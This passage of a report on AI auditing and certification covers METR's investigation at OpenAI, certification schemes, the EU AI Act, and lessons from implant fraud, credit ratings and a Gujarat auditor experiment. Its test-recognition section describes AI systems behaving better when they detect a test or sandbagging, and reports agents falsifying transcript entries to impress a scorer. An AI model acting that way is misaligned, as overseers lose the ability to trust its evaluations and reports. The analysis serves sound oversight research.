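OpenAI's control over access and publication was probably a bigger threat to independence than the credits. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. METR stated that, apart from the removals noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR also admitted that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future had affected its judgement during drafting and editing, although it stood by its findings.

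A commenter on the online forum LessWrong, responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for the investigation's terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a wider kind of investigation that METR itself had proposed. Investigators would trace misbehaviour back to the training that caused it and assess whether the developer's repairs would work, which could take weeks or months. The six days at OpenAI produced good evidence about what the agents did, but a customer can't use it to judge whether the company has fixed the problem.

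### When a system recognises the test

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting nearly 500,000 diesel cars with software that could detect an official emissions test. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The laboratories had measured the exhaust correctly, but their results didn't apply to normal driving.

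An AI system can cause the same problem if it detects signs that a task is artificial. It may behave better than usual, or it may deliberately do worse on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their test-detecting software deliberately, so an inspector could in principle find it by reading the code. A model could learn a similar habit in training without anyone intending it, and reading the code would not reveal it.

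Suppose a system misbehaves in 5% of real tasks but recognises 98% of tests and behaves well in those. It will fail only one test in 1,000. An auditor who runs 300 tests has a 74% chance of seeing no failures, and may conclude that the true rate is below 1%. Running 30,000 tests would only make the auditor more confident that the rate is below 1%, when it is actually 5%.

The auditor needs tests that look more like real work. It can build them from real requests, with customers' permission, and check records of how the system behaves after release. Researchers caught Volkswagen in a similar way, by measuring the exhaust of cars on the road. An auditor with access to the model's internals can also look for signs that the model is holding back, though finding none doesn't prove that it isn't.

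The record of a test can be unreliable too. METR found that agents had falsified some entries in about 7% of the transcripts because they wrongly believed the scorer would read those entries. The examples it found were small and obvious, but it couldn't exclude subtler ones. Auditors should therefore take their records from a system the AI under test can't alter.

### How findings age

An audit finding, like a sample result, can go out of date when the model, its tools or its use changes. Brundage and colleagues warn that some conclusions could become misleading within days or weeks.

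Some audit findings will be out of date before the auditor publishes them. If a company makes an important change every four weeks on average, at random times, the chance that nothing important changes during a six-week audit is about 22%.

Brundage and colleagues propose checking each part of a company about as often as it changes. Auditors would review management and safety culture once or twice a year, and return after events such as a new release or a serious incident. Software would monitor the fastest-changing parts continuously. For example, it could send a chatbot the same 500 harmful requests every day and alert the auditor if the share the chatbot refuses drops from 99% to 95%. The auditor would have to replace some of the requests regularly, in case the developer tuned the system to them.

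A customer also needs to know that the model on sale is the one the auditor examined. Researchers are working on statistical "fingerprints" that could reveal a change in a model's weights from its answers alone. There has been little research on whether these methods would also detect a change in the system's instructions or filters.

Auditors should list the conditions each finding depends on, such as the model version, the safeguards and the tools the system can use. When one of these changes materially, the finding should lapse until someone rechecks it. There is no agreed definition of a material change, and the size of an update is a poor guide, because a new model version may behave almost identically to the old one, while a single new permission can let a chatbot spend a customer's money.

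A retest can be much smaller than the original audit if the auditor has recorded which findings depend on which conditions. A new model calls for new tests of its abilities and safeguards, but the auditor doesn't need to interview the security staff again if their work hasn't changed.

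## Issuing a certificate: standards, accreditation and expiry

Few customers will read a full audit report, and many cannot because the developer keeps it private. A certificate gives them a short substitute. Its value depends on what the standard requires, how the certifier tested, and whether anyone checks the certifier.

### The chain behind a certificate

A certificate usually depends on three organisations. A standards body writes the criteria, a certifier tests against them, and an accreditor checks the certifier. The accreditor reviews the certifier's procedures and its staff's qualifications, and watches some of its audits. The main accreditors include the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) in the United States and the United Kingdom Accreditation Service. Accreditors also review one another, so that a buyer in one country can rely on a certificate issued in another.

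In January 2026, the accounting firm AARC-360 announced in *AARC 360 Earns ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification Body Status* (2026) that it could certify companies' systems for managing AI. Its accreditor had judged the firm competent to do this work, but had not examined any of the firm's future clients and won't examine most of them.

Even when accreditation works well, a certificate can cover the wrong thing. In *Artificial Intelligence Certification*, Hadfield, Arai and colleagues (2024) describe early AI standards that set out how a company should make decisions but not whether those decisions should aim for safety, efficiency or profit. They want governments to settle these goals, because otherwise certifiers don't know what to look for and purchasers can't compare certificates. They also point out that certifiers won't train staff and build tests until they expect customers to ask for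 certificates, and customers are unlikely to ask while there are few certifiers.

### Underwriters Laboratories

Electrical goods posed a similar problem in the 1890s. In 1893 William Henry Merrill, an electrical engineer from Boston, went to Chicago to inspect wiring at the World's Columbian Exposition for fire insurers. The next year he used insurers' money to open a small testing laboratory there, which became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). Insurers lost money when a badly made lamp burned down a building, so they wanted to know which products were dangerous before they wrote policies. The laboratory's backers would therefore have lost money if it had passed a dangerous product.

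UL began by testing samples, but a good sample doesn't prove that the factory will keep making the product the same way. A manufacturer could submit a lamp with thick insulation, pass, and then switch to something cheaper. In 1906 UL started sending inspectors to factories. Its certification now works roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer submits samples, and UL tests them against a published safety standard.
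2. UL writes a detailed description of the product that passed, including its critical parts and materials.
3. The manufacturer signs a contract that allows UL to visit the factory without warning, often several times a year.
4. The inspector compares what is on the production line with the description, and may send samples back for testing.
5. If the product has changed, the manufacturer has to correct it or remove the UL mark.

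UL owns the mark, so it can take legal action against anyone who uses it without permission. For some products the manufacturer also has to obtain the labels through UL, which lets the inspector compare the number of labels ordered with the number of products shipped. A factory that shipped 50,000 heaters but ordered only 10,000 labels, for example, would have to explain the difference.

UL writes many of the standards it tests against, which could let it favor its own clients. This risk is limited because rival laboratories can certify products to the same standards, and because UL must satisfy the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which decides which laboratories may approve electrical equipment for workplaces.

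Factory visits are harder to copy for AI. A heater stays much the same after it leaves the factory, but a company can change a chatbot overnight for every customer, or give different customers different versions. An inspector would need a reliable way to identify the version in use and to check far more often than a few times a year.

### What current AI certificates cover

An AI company can already show customers several kinds of outside approval, and they cover quite different things.

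| | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | How an organisation manages AI | A service provider's controls over its information systems | A particular AI agent |
| Who writes the criteria | International standards bodies | American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) | Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) |
| Who checks the auditor | National accreditors | State licensing boards and peer reviewers | AIUC |
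| Result | Certificate | Report with an opinion and test results | Certificate |
| Usual cycle | Three years, with yearly visits | A new report about once a year | One year, with quarterly retests |

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, requires an organisation to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and keep correcting its own procedures, but it sets no maximum error rate. A company whose chatbot answers 90% of questions correctly can earn the same certificate as one whose chatbot answers 99% correctly, if both manage their risks as the standard requires.

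A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets out what certifiers' auditors must know about AI and how they should plan audits. It was not published until July 2025. ANAB had already granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024, according to Sensiba, an accounting firm that sells these audits. The first certifiers therefore qualified under general rules for auditing management systems.

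SOC 2, an older scheme, produces a report rather than a certificate in the strict sense. A licensed accounting firm writes the report after examining a service provider's controls against the AICPA's "trust services criteria". The examination always covers security, and the provider can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months.

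A SOC 2 report can be more informative than a certificate because it lists what the auditor tested and found. If a provider requires a second engineer to approve every software change, the auditor might inspect 25 changes and report that two lacked approval. But the provider writes its own rules to meet the SOC 2 criteria, and an auditor can confirm that a model is protected from unauthorised changes without testing whether it gives good answers.

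SOC 2 reports may soon cover AI more fully. The AICPA opened a consultation on new SOC 2 criteria in late October 2026 (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*), and comments close on 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). The accounting firm KPMG expects the revision to shorten the criteria and cover newer technologies such as AI.

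### AIUC-1 and who stands behind it

AIUC-1 is the only one of the three that requires technical tests of how an AI agent behaves. AIUC, a venture-backed start-up that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser describes it as a set of more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. According to the accounting firm Schellman (2026), a consortium of more than 60 corporate security leaders developed it. AIUC also worked with the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation.

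The vendor and its auditor first decide which agent to assess. A vendor with several agents typically starts with the riskiest, according to Schellman, the first firm that AIUC authorised to do these audits. The auditor then examines the agent's working code, settings and logs. AIUC tests the agent with adversarial prompts and, if the results are good enough, issues the certificate. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter, and the auditor returns each year.

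In August 2026 KPMG obtained a certificate for aIQ Capture, an agent that interviews the firm's staff by voice and summarises what they know. KPMG (2026) reported more than 900 tests, including prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads, and attempts to make the agent invent facts. If there were nine kinds of test with 100 attempts each, seeing no failures on one kind would support a failure rate below about 3% for that kind of attack. Attackers may also use attacks the testers never tried. A KPMG representative told CFO Dive that the certificate is "evidence of rigor" but doesn't provide immunity from risks. The certificate doesn't cover any other KPMG agent.

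Zeltser warns that a vendor can meet some AIUC-1 requirements with documents and no testing in the areas of safety and society, where the criteria call for judgement. He advises buyers to find out what testing was done for those parts.

AIUC also accredits the auditors. The audit firm Sensiba received provisional accreditation in the summer of 2026, then audited Cresta, which makes AI for customer service, while AIUC watched. It announced full accreditation on 4 November (Sensiba, 2026). Established accreditors also watch certifiers at work, but unlike them, AIUC wrote the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser cites the critic Zack Korman, who sees conflicts of interest at every step.

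AIUC's founders reply that their company would pay if a certified agent caused insured losses, so it has an incentive to test properly. Merrill's backers had the same incentive. But rival laboratories and a federal agency act as a check on UL's standards, while AIUC accredits on its own authority. AIUC is also so new that few buyers can have seen how it behaves when a large client fails a test.

On 19 October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint product that they call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It combines a SOC 2 examination with an AIUC-1 certificate and quarterly retests, according to Schellman's chief executive (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). The AICPA's magazine, the Journal of Accountancy, describes it as a pilot and expects a full launch in early 2027.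 The partnership puts licensed accountants alongside AIUC's testers, but it wouldn't by itself give those testers an outside accreditor.

### When Europe requires an outside assessor

These certificates are voluntary, although a large customer may insist on one. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, however, providers of "high-risk" systems must show that the systems meet the law's requirements before selling them, a process the Act calls conformity assessment. In most cases the provider can do the assessment itself, but in some cases it must be done by an outside "notified body", a certifier that a national authority has designated.

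| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometrics, such as identifying people by their faces | The provider may choose self-assessment if it fully applies the EU's harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body |
| Hiring, education, credit scoring, critical infrastructure and the other listed uses | The provider |
| Safety-related AI in products such as medical devices | Whoever assesses the product under its own safety law, often a notified body |

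A company that sells software for ranking job applicants can assess its own product and put the CE mark on it. Buyers may think the mark means an outsider has checked the software. If a notified body was involved in the assessment, its identification number follows the mark.

When a notified body assesses a biometric system, it examines the provider's quality management and the system's technical documents. It can see the training and test data, and it has to run its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory. It can examine the model's internals only after other reasonable methods have proved insufficient. The certificate lasts at most four years for a biometric system and five for AI in a regulated product. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, unless the provider planned the change in advance and the original assessment covered it.

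These duties have not started yet. An amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission had proposed a delay because the technical standards were late and some countries had been slow to appoint the necessary authorities. Public consultation on the first of the planned European standards, which covers quality management, began only in October 2025.

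Late standards matter most for biometrics. Without a harmonised standard, a provider of face-recognition software cannot assess its own product and must use a notified body. If the standards are delayed again, more providers will need notified bodies, and those bodies will have less guidance on what to test. Hadfield and colleagues warned in 2024 that the Act depends on a well-developed certification market, much of which did not yet exist.

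### A certified quality system and fraudulent implants

One of the worst failures of notified bodies in other industries involved breast implants. Hundreds of thousands of women received silicone implants made by a French company, Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system, which allowed PIP to put the CE mark on its implants. In March 2010 French inspectors found that PIP had been filling many of them with a cheap silicone gel that no regulator had approved for medical use. PIP went into liquidation, and a French court later convicted its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of fraud.

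TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between November 1998 and November 2008. It announced every visit, and it never examined PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. PIP's documents described the approved gel, and its staff could hide the unapproved gel before the auditors arrived, so twice as many announced visits might have found nothing more.

Two cheap checks could have exposed the fraud. If three-quarters of the implants contained the wrong gel, a laboratory that tested two random implants from hospital shelves would have had about a 94% chance of finding at least one. The other check was to compare the manufacturer's gel invoices with its output. For example, a factory needs three tonnes of gel to make 10,000 implants with 300 grams in each. If its invoices show only one tonne of the approved gel, at least two-thirds of the implants contain something else.

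Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who received PIP implants in 2008 and had them removed in 2012, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that the company would have discovered the fraud if it had checked the delivery notes and invoices. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the medical-device rules required.

In February 2017, the EU court ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its duties. The court also held that the rules existed to protect patients, but that national law determined when a patient could claim damages from a certifier. In June 2017, the German court dismissed Schmitt's claim.

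In France, a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, and an appeal court cleared it in 2015. France's highest civil court overturned that decision in 2018, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found the certifier negligent. A certifier's duties to the people who rely on its certificate can thus depend on which country's courts hear the case.

Since the PIP scandal, the EU has required notified bodies to make unannounced visits to medical device manufacturers at least once every five years and to test samples of their products. The AI Act allows notified bodies to run extra tests during periodic audits but doesn't expressly require surprise visits. An AI provider with good documentation could therefore prepare a system specially for the audit, as PIP did with its factory. An auditor could use an ordinary customer account to send requests that the provider can't distinguish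 from real use, which would be roughly equivalent to testing an implant taken from a hospital shelf.

### SOC 2 reports from a template

PIP deceived its certifier, but a certifier can also fail by testing too little, and in 2026 this became a prominent concern about SOC 2. Start-ups often need a report quickly, before a large customer will sign a contract. Compliance software can collect the evidence automatically and fill in much of the text. The fear is that some accounting firms then sign a standard report with the client's name inserted, having tested little. Zeltser writes that promises of "fast and easy" audits have threatened the credibility of SOC reports, and he expects the same pressure on AIUC-1's auditors.

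Similar wording in two audit reports can be reasonable, because two small companies that use the same cloud provider and compliance software may have nearly identical controls. Identical test results are more suspicious, especially if they include the same typing errors or mention a system the client doesn't use. It is worse still if the auditor wrote its conclusions before the client supplied any evidence.

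The AICPA has responded through peer review, in which another accounting firm examines a sample of a firm's work, normally every three years. Its Peer Review Board issued guidance to help reviewers identify risks in SOC 2 work and reinforce its quality, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Peer review reaches the right people, but a sample can miss deficient reports. If 10% of a firm's reports are seriously deficient, a reviewer who reads three at random has about a 73% chance of seeing none of them.

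A reviewer can catch templated reports more easily by comparing a firm's reports with each other. Software could search all of them for repeated test results in minutes, and a person could then ask the firm for the original evidence behind the suspicious ones. Clients would have to consent, since SOC 2 reports are usually confidential.

The proposed new criteria may make a careful auditor's report more useful to customers buying AI services, but they can't ensure that auditors do the tests.

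### Process or performance

A process certificate is easier to apply across many companies, and it can cover things that no test reveals, such as who has the authority to stop a release. PIP shows the danger of relying on process certificates alone. A performance certificate gives more information about the product, but it covers only the behaviour that somebody thought to measure, and vendors may tune their systems to pass the tests.

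Buyers can ask for both. Fieldguide, which sells AI tools to auditors, advertises in *What AIUC-1 Certification Means for AI in Audit* that it holds AIUC-1, ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 Type 2. Together these give a fuller picture than any one of them, but they are not three independent checks. Sensiba promotes efficiencies for clients that pursue several certifications, since AIUC-1 and ISO/IEC 42001 overlap on governance and data security. If an auditor uses the same misleading document for two certificates, both will contain the same mistake.

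### Pass marks and second attempts

A pass/fail certificate is simple to read, but it doesn't show how far above the pass mark a system scored. If the pass mark is 95%, a system that resists 96% of attacks and one that resists 99.9% get the same certificate, even though the first fails 40 times as often. The vendor of the weaker system has little reason to improve it once it has passed.

Luck also matters near the pass mark. If the pass mark is 95 out of 100, an agent that resists 93% of attacks on average has about a 29% chance of passing a single test. If the vendor can try three times with fresh questions and report only the best result, the chance rises to about 64%. A certifier should therefore publish the score, the number of tests and any failed attempts. SOC 2 reports already list the exceptions the auditor found, though only customers who obtain the report can see them.

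### Scope

Brundage and colleagues' warning about mistaking a part for the whole applies especially to a one-page certificate. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", and Zeltser notes that this lets each vendor choose what to submit. He advises buyers to find out which model versions, tools and data flows the audit covered, because a certificate for "the agent" may not apply to what they use.

Many agents also run on another company's model. If an agent leaks customer data, the fault may lie in the model, in the agent's instructions or in the deployer's settings. Hadfield and colleagues note that there is no agreed division of these responsibilities, so a certifier cannot tell which company has to prove a given claim. Until there is one, the certificate should name the suppliers whose work the certifier accepted without checking.

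### Expiry and withdrawal

An AI certificate, like the audit findings behind it, should lapse when the system changes materially, but it also needs a fixed expiry date. An agent updated monthly and tested quarterly would go through three versions between tests, and the next test would examine only the latest.

More frequent tests still find faults sooner. Suppose a fault appears at a random time and each test has a 50% chance of catching it. The fault would last 18 months on average with yearly tests, and four and a half months with quarterly tests. But the buyer benefits only if it learns the result. Zeltser points out that an AIUC-1 certificate reflects only the annual audit, so buyers should ask for evidence from the latest retest.

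The standard can change as well. AIUC updates AIUC-1 every quarter, so a certificate that is 11 months old may be three editions behind. The certificate should state which edition the certifier used.

Withdrawing a certificate is useful only if customers find out. A UL inspector can have the mark removed from heaters still in the factory, but an AI vendor can leave an old badge on its website for months. A public register would solve most of this if it listed each certificate's scope, date and status, and if vendors had to link their badges to it. Certifiers should also decide in advance what happens after a failed retest. A short suspension might be enough for a fault that the vendor can fix in a week, but the certifier should withdraw the certificate for deliberate concealment.

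### Proving that the certifier is competent

In September 2026 several leading AI companies signed a White House accord that calls for outside auditors or evaluators. Desai objects that it doesn't define who qualifies or what independence requires. She wants assessors to disclose their commercial ties, explain their methods and submit to outside quality reviews. She also argues that a firm's objectivity deserves scrutiny if it helped design the controls it is checking. Her company, Schellman, sells accredited assessments and would gain from such rules, but the argument is sound. It may even apply to Schellman. In its announcement about AIUC-1, the company offers clients "certification guidance" along with independent evidence collection. Explaining the certification process to clients is harmless, but the conflict she describes would arise if the guidance included advice on how to build the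 controls.

A buyer should look up an accreditation in the accreditor's register instead of relying on a press release. In a November announcement, Sensiba said it received accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 eight months after the standard came out. Its website dates the accreditation to May 2025, about 17 months after the standard's publication. The eight months seem to be counted from when ANAB first accredited any firm. The error is harmless, but an accreditor's register would also show whether an accreditation is still valid and what it covers.

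Accreditation mostly confirms that a certifier has trained people and suitable procedures, but it doesn't measure how many faults the certifier misses. Testing laboratories in other fields use proficiency tests to check this. An organiser sends the same sample to many laboratories and compares their answers with a known value. An AI accreditor could do the same with an agent that contains, say, 20 planted faults. If one certifier found 18 and another found 6, buyers would have a reason to pay more for the first. The accreditor would have to build a new agent for each round, because certifiers would soon learn the faults in the old one.

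## Deciding who chooses and pays the verifier

A verifier must be willing to report faults as well as able to find them. In most of the schemes described so far, the company being checked chooses the verifier and pays its fee. This client-pays model is convenient because the company has the money, the evidence and a reason to want the certificate. But a verifier that refuses to certify a client may lose the next contract, and a client that dislikes one verifier's conclusion can hire another.

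### The arithmetic of shopping

Suppose each verifier wrongly passes a bad product 10% of the time, and the verifiers' mistakes are independent. If a client may try five of them, the chance that all five reject the product is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the client has a 41% chance of getting at least one pass.

Buyers see that a product passed, but not how many attempts it took. Suppose 20 of every 100 products are bad, good products always pass, and a bad product has an independent 10% chance of passing on each attempt. About 2.4% of certified products are bad if each maker gets one attempt, and about 9.3% are bad if each maker gets up to five.

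Verifiers that use similar tests make similar mistakes, so real clients may gain less from shopping around than this. Knowing which verifier is lenient increases the gain. If one of the five verifiers passes half of all bad products, the chance that at least one of them passes a bad product rises to 67%, and a client that tries the lenient one first may need only one attempt.

The way verifiers charge also affects whether a firm can profit by shopping around for a pass. In the earlier example of three firms selling reports, a false pass let the firm that checked nothing sell a $30,000 report for $120,000. A 10% chance of gaining the extra $90,000 is worth $9,000, so the firm wouldn't pay a $10,000 fee for one attempt. If verifiers charge only when the client uses the certificate, failed attempts are free and the firm can keep trying until somebody passes it. Up-front fees make shopping around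 more expensive, and a public register that listed every check before it began would let buyers see the failures too.

### What an honest certifier may leave out

The economist Alessandro Lizzeri showed in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999) that a certifier that never lies can still tell buyers very little. In his model, sellers know the quality of their goods but buyers don't. A single certifier, which can measure quality perfectly, announces a fee and a rule for what it will disclose.

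Suppose the goods are worth anything from $0 to $100, with every value equally likely. If the certifier publishes exact values, sellers of poor goods won't pay, because publication would hurt them. The certifier's most profitable fee is $25, which the better half of sellers will pay, so it earns an average of $12.50 per seller.

Alternatively, the certifier can give a certificate to everyone who pays and disclose nothing else. Certified goods are then worth $50 on average. If buyers assume that anything without a certificate is worthless, every seller will pay up to $50 for one. The certifier earns four times as much, and buyers learn nothing about which goods are better. More generally, Lizzeri found that a monopoly certifier may reveal only whether quality meets a minimum standard.

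Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. In his model, buyers know each certifier's rule, so the seller of a good product gains by choosing an informative certifier. Shopping around for certification, by contrast, helps sellers when buyers can't see the rejections or can't tell a strict certifier from a lenient one. Someone looking at an AI vendor's badge is closer to that situation.

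### Credit ratings before 2008

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Rating agencies originally sold their ratings to investors. In the 1970s the main American agencies began charging the issuers of the debt instead, partly because photocopiers let investors share ratings without paying. Financial rules also came to rely on ratings, so an issuer without a good one lost many potential buyers.

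*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) uses the rating of mortgage securities as a warning for AI. By the early 2000s, banks were bundling thousands of mortgages into securities and needed AAA ratings to sell them. A bank could show a planned deal to several rating agencies, hear their preliminary views and hire the most favorable one. Agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages, investors relied on those ratings, and the securities lost their value when the housing market collapsed.

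A bad forecast doesn't prove a conflict of interest, since the agencies might have misjudged house prices. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) summarises two studies that help to separate these explanations. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams within one agency. The team that monitored existing ratings judged complex mortgage securities more accurately than the team that dealt with clients, and the gap between their judgements predicted later downgrades. The agency apparently could have issued more accurate ratings than it did. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that issuers paid and an agency that investors paid. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency had more business to lose.

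The way rating agencies competed may have been a bigger problem than issuers shopping for the best rating. In *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (2013), Griffin, Nickerson and Tang found that AAA securities rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one. If shopping were the only problem, a second AAA should have been reassuring. They concluded that agencies had instead relaxed their judgements to match more lenient rivals. Asking an AI vendor for two certificates may therefore add little if both certifiers are competing for its business.

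After the crash, reforms left issuers choosing and paying the rating agencies. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement requiring the agencies to charge for their ratings up front. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 limited the other services that agencies could sell to issuers and told federal regulators to stop relying on ratings in their rules. The US Senate had voted for a board that would assign agencies to deals, but the final law only required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea. The commission reported in 2012 and never set one up.

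Client payment survived partly because the alternatives also have problems. Investors can use a published rating without paying for it, so an agency funded by subscriptions has to keep its ratings private, which makes them less useful to everyone else. Investors aren't neutral either, because a fund that already owns a bond doesn't want it downgraded. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enacted reform, in any industry, that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

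### The Gujarat experiment

They tested such a reform in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to choose and pay an auditor for a yearly environmental audit. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the air and wastewater, and reports to the plant and the state regulator.

Plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. Duflo and colleagues inferred that auditors often weren't taking all the measurements, even though the regulator could strike off an auditor for a false report and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

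The two-year experiment, which they ran with the regulator, covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 plants under the usual system and randomly chose 233 for a new one, which had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool of money raised for the study paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
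- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor. Auditors knew about these "back-checks" but not where they would happen.
- In the second year, an auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000.

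Late in the second year, the engineers also back-checked some plants under the usual system, without warning the auditors. At these plants, 29% of audits falsely reported that the plant met the pollution standard. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than a suspiciously good result. Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or 80%, to roughly 6%.

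In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from honest firms taking over the work.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants in the other group, a modest reduction relative to the differences between plants. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an accurate report because the regulator reserves its harshest penalties for them.

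The experiment can't separate the effects of random auditor assignment, flat pay and back-checks, because the plants received all three as one package. The accuracy payments came a year later, and non-experimental evidence suggests they helped further. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the package depend on each other. Without back-checks, a plant could bribe an assigned auditor. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would profit from a reputation for leniency even with some back-checks. An assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the cost of the measurements has a reason to invent them.

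### What carries over to AI

Back-checks would suit the parts of an AI audit that a second team can repeat. Suppose an auditor reports the results of 200 tests and a second team reruns 40 of them at random. If the auditor falsified a tenth of the results and a rerun always exposes a false one, the second team has about a 99% chance of catching at least one. The developer would have to preserve the exact version the auditor tested, since a model can change in ten days, the usual gap between the two visits in Gujarat. Back-checks are less useful for judgements, such as whether a safety team has enough authority, because two honest auditors may disagree.

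Random assignment is harder to copy. Gujarat had dozens of interchangeable audit firms, while only a few organisations, specialising in different risks, can examine the most advanced AI systems. The plants also faced a regulator that could fine them or cut off their electricity. A truthful audit of an AI company may change much less if nobody has the power to act on it.

### Evaluators inside the AI companies

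On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon said his company would do the same. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced a first partner six days later. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, would test Anthropic's models and their safeguards from inside, with access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Their combined investment would average at least $400 million a year, enough for more than 600 AAL-1 audits annually at the upper end of Brundage and colleagues' cost estimate.

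Anthropic pays Accenture directly, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, although Anthropic says funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Accenture is also Anthropic's commercial partner. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude (Anthropic, 2025), so a damning report on Claude could hurt Accenture's own sales. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) notes that Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier. That partnership makes Accenture less dependent on Anthropic, but it also gives Accenture business ties to both companies that have promised to admit evaluators.

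More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on the day of the Accenture announcement. They wanted embedded evaluators to have no other significant business with frontier AI companies, not to be owned or controlled by those companies, and to accept no payment that depends on what they find. The ban on other business would seem to exclude Accenture.

METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, although it accepted free computing credits from OpenAI for that investigation. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The employees can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.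 Anthropic doesn't pay METR but did choose it. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

OpenAI had not presented its own plan by mid-October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. It later said it was finalising contracts. Meanwhile, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and METR reported on 22 October that they had found several new vulnerabilities. Outside testers can therefore also do useful work under shorter arrangements.

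### The case for and against embedding

Embedded evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about its release and question staff as problems arise. METR's investigators at OpenAI couldn't search the company's records themselves, and at first they saw only about 30% of the relevant activity. A permanent team that could search the records might have noticed the gap sooner. It could also recheck findings as the models change.

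According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares hosting independent evaluators to banking, where supervisors place examiners inside large banks because outsiders can't see all the risks. Anthropic admits that the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is that bank examiners work for the government, and a bank can't choose friendlier ones.

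Close contact can also weaken evaluators' judgement. Kalkar and colleagues cite *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), an analysis by Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva of the advocacy group Center for Democracy and Technology. It warns that many evaluators already share social networks and ideas about AI risk with the companies' staff. Six people who spend months in Anthropic's offices may come to see its problems as its employees do. Kalkar and colleagues add that evaluators inside a developer will tend to ask the same questions as the developer, and may neglect how AI affects schools, hospitals and other users.

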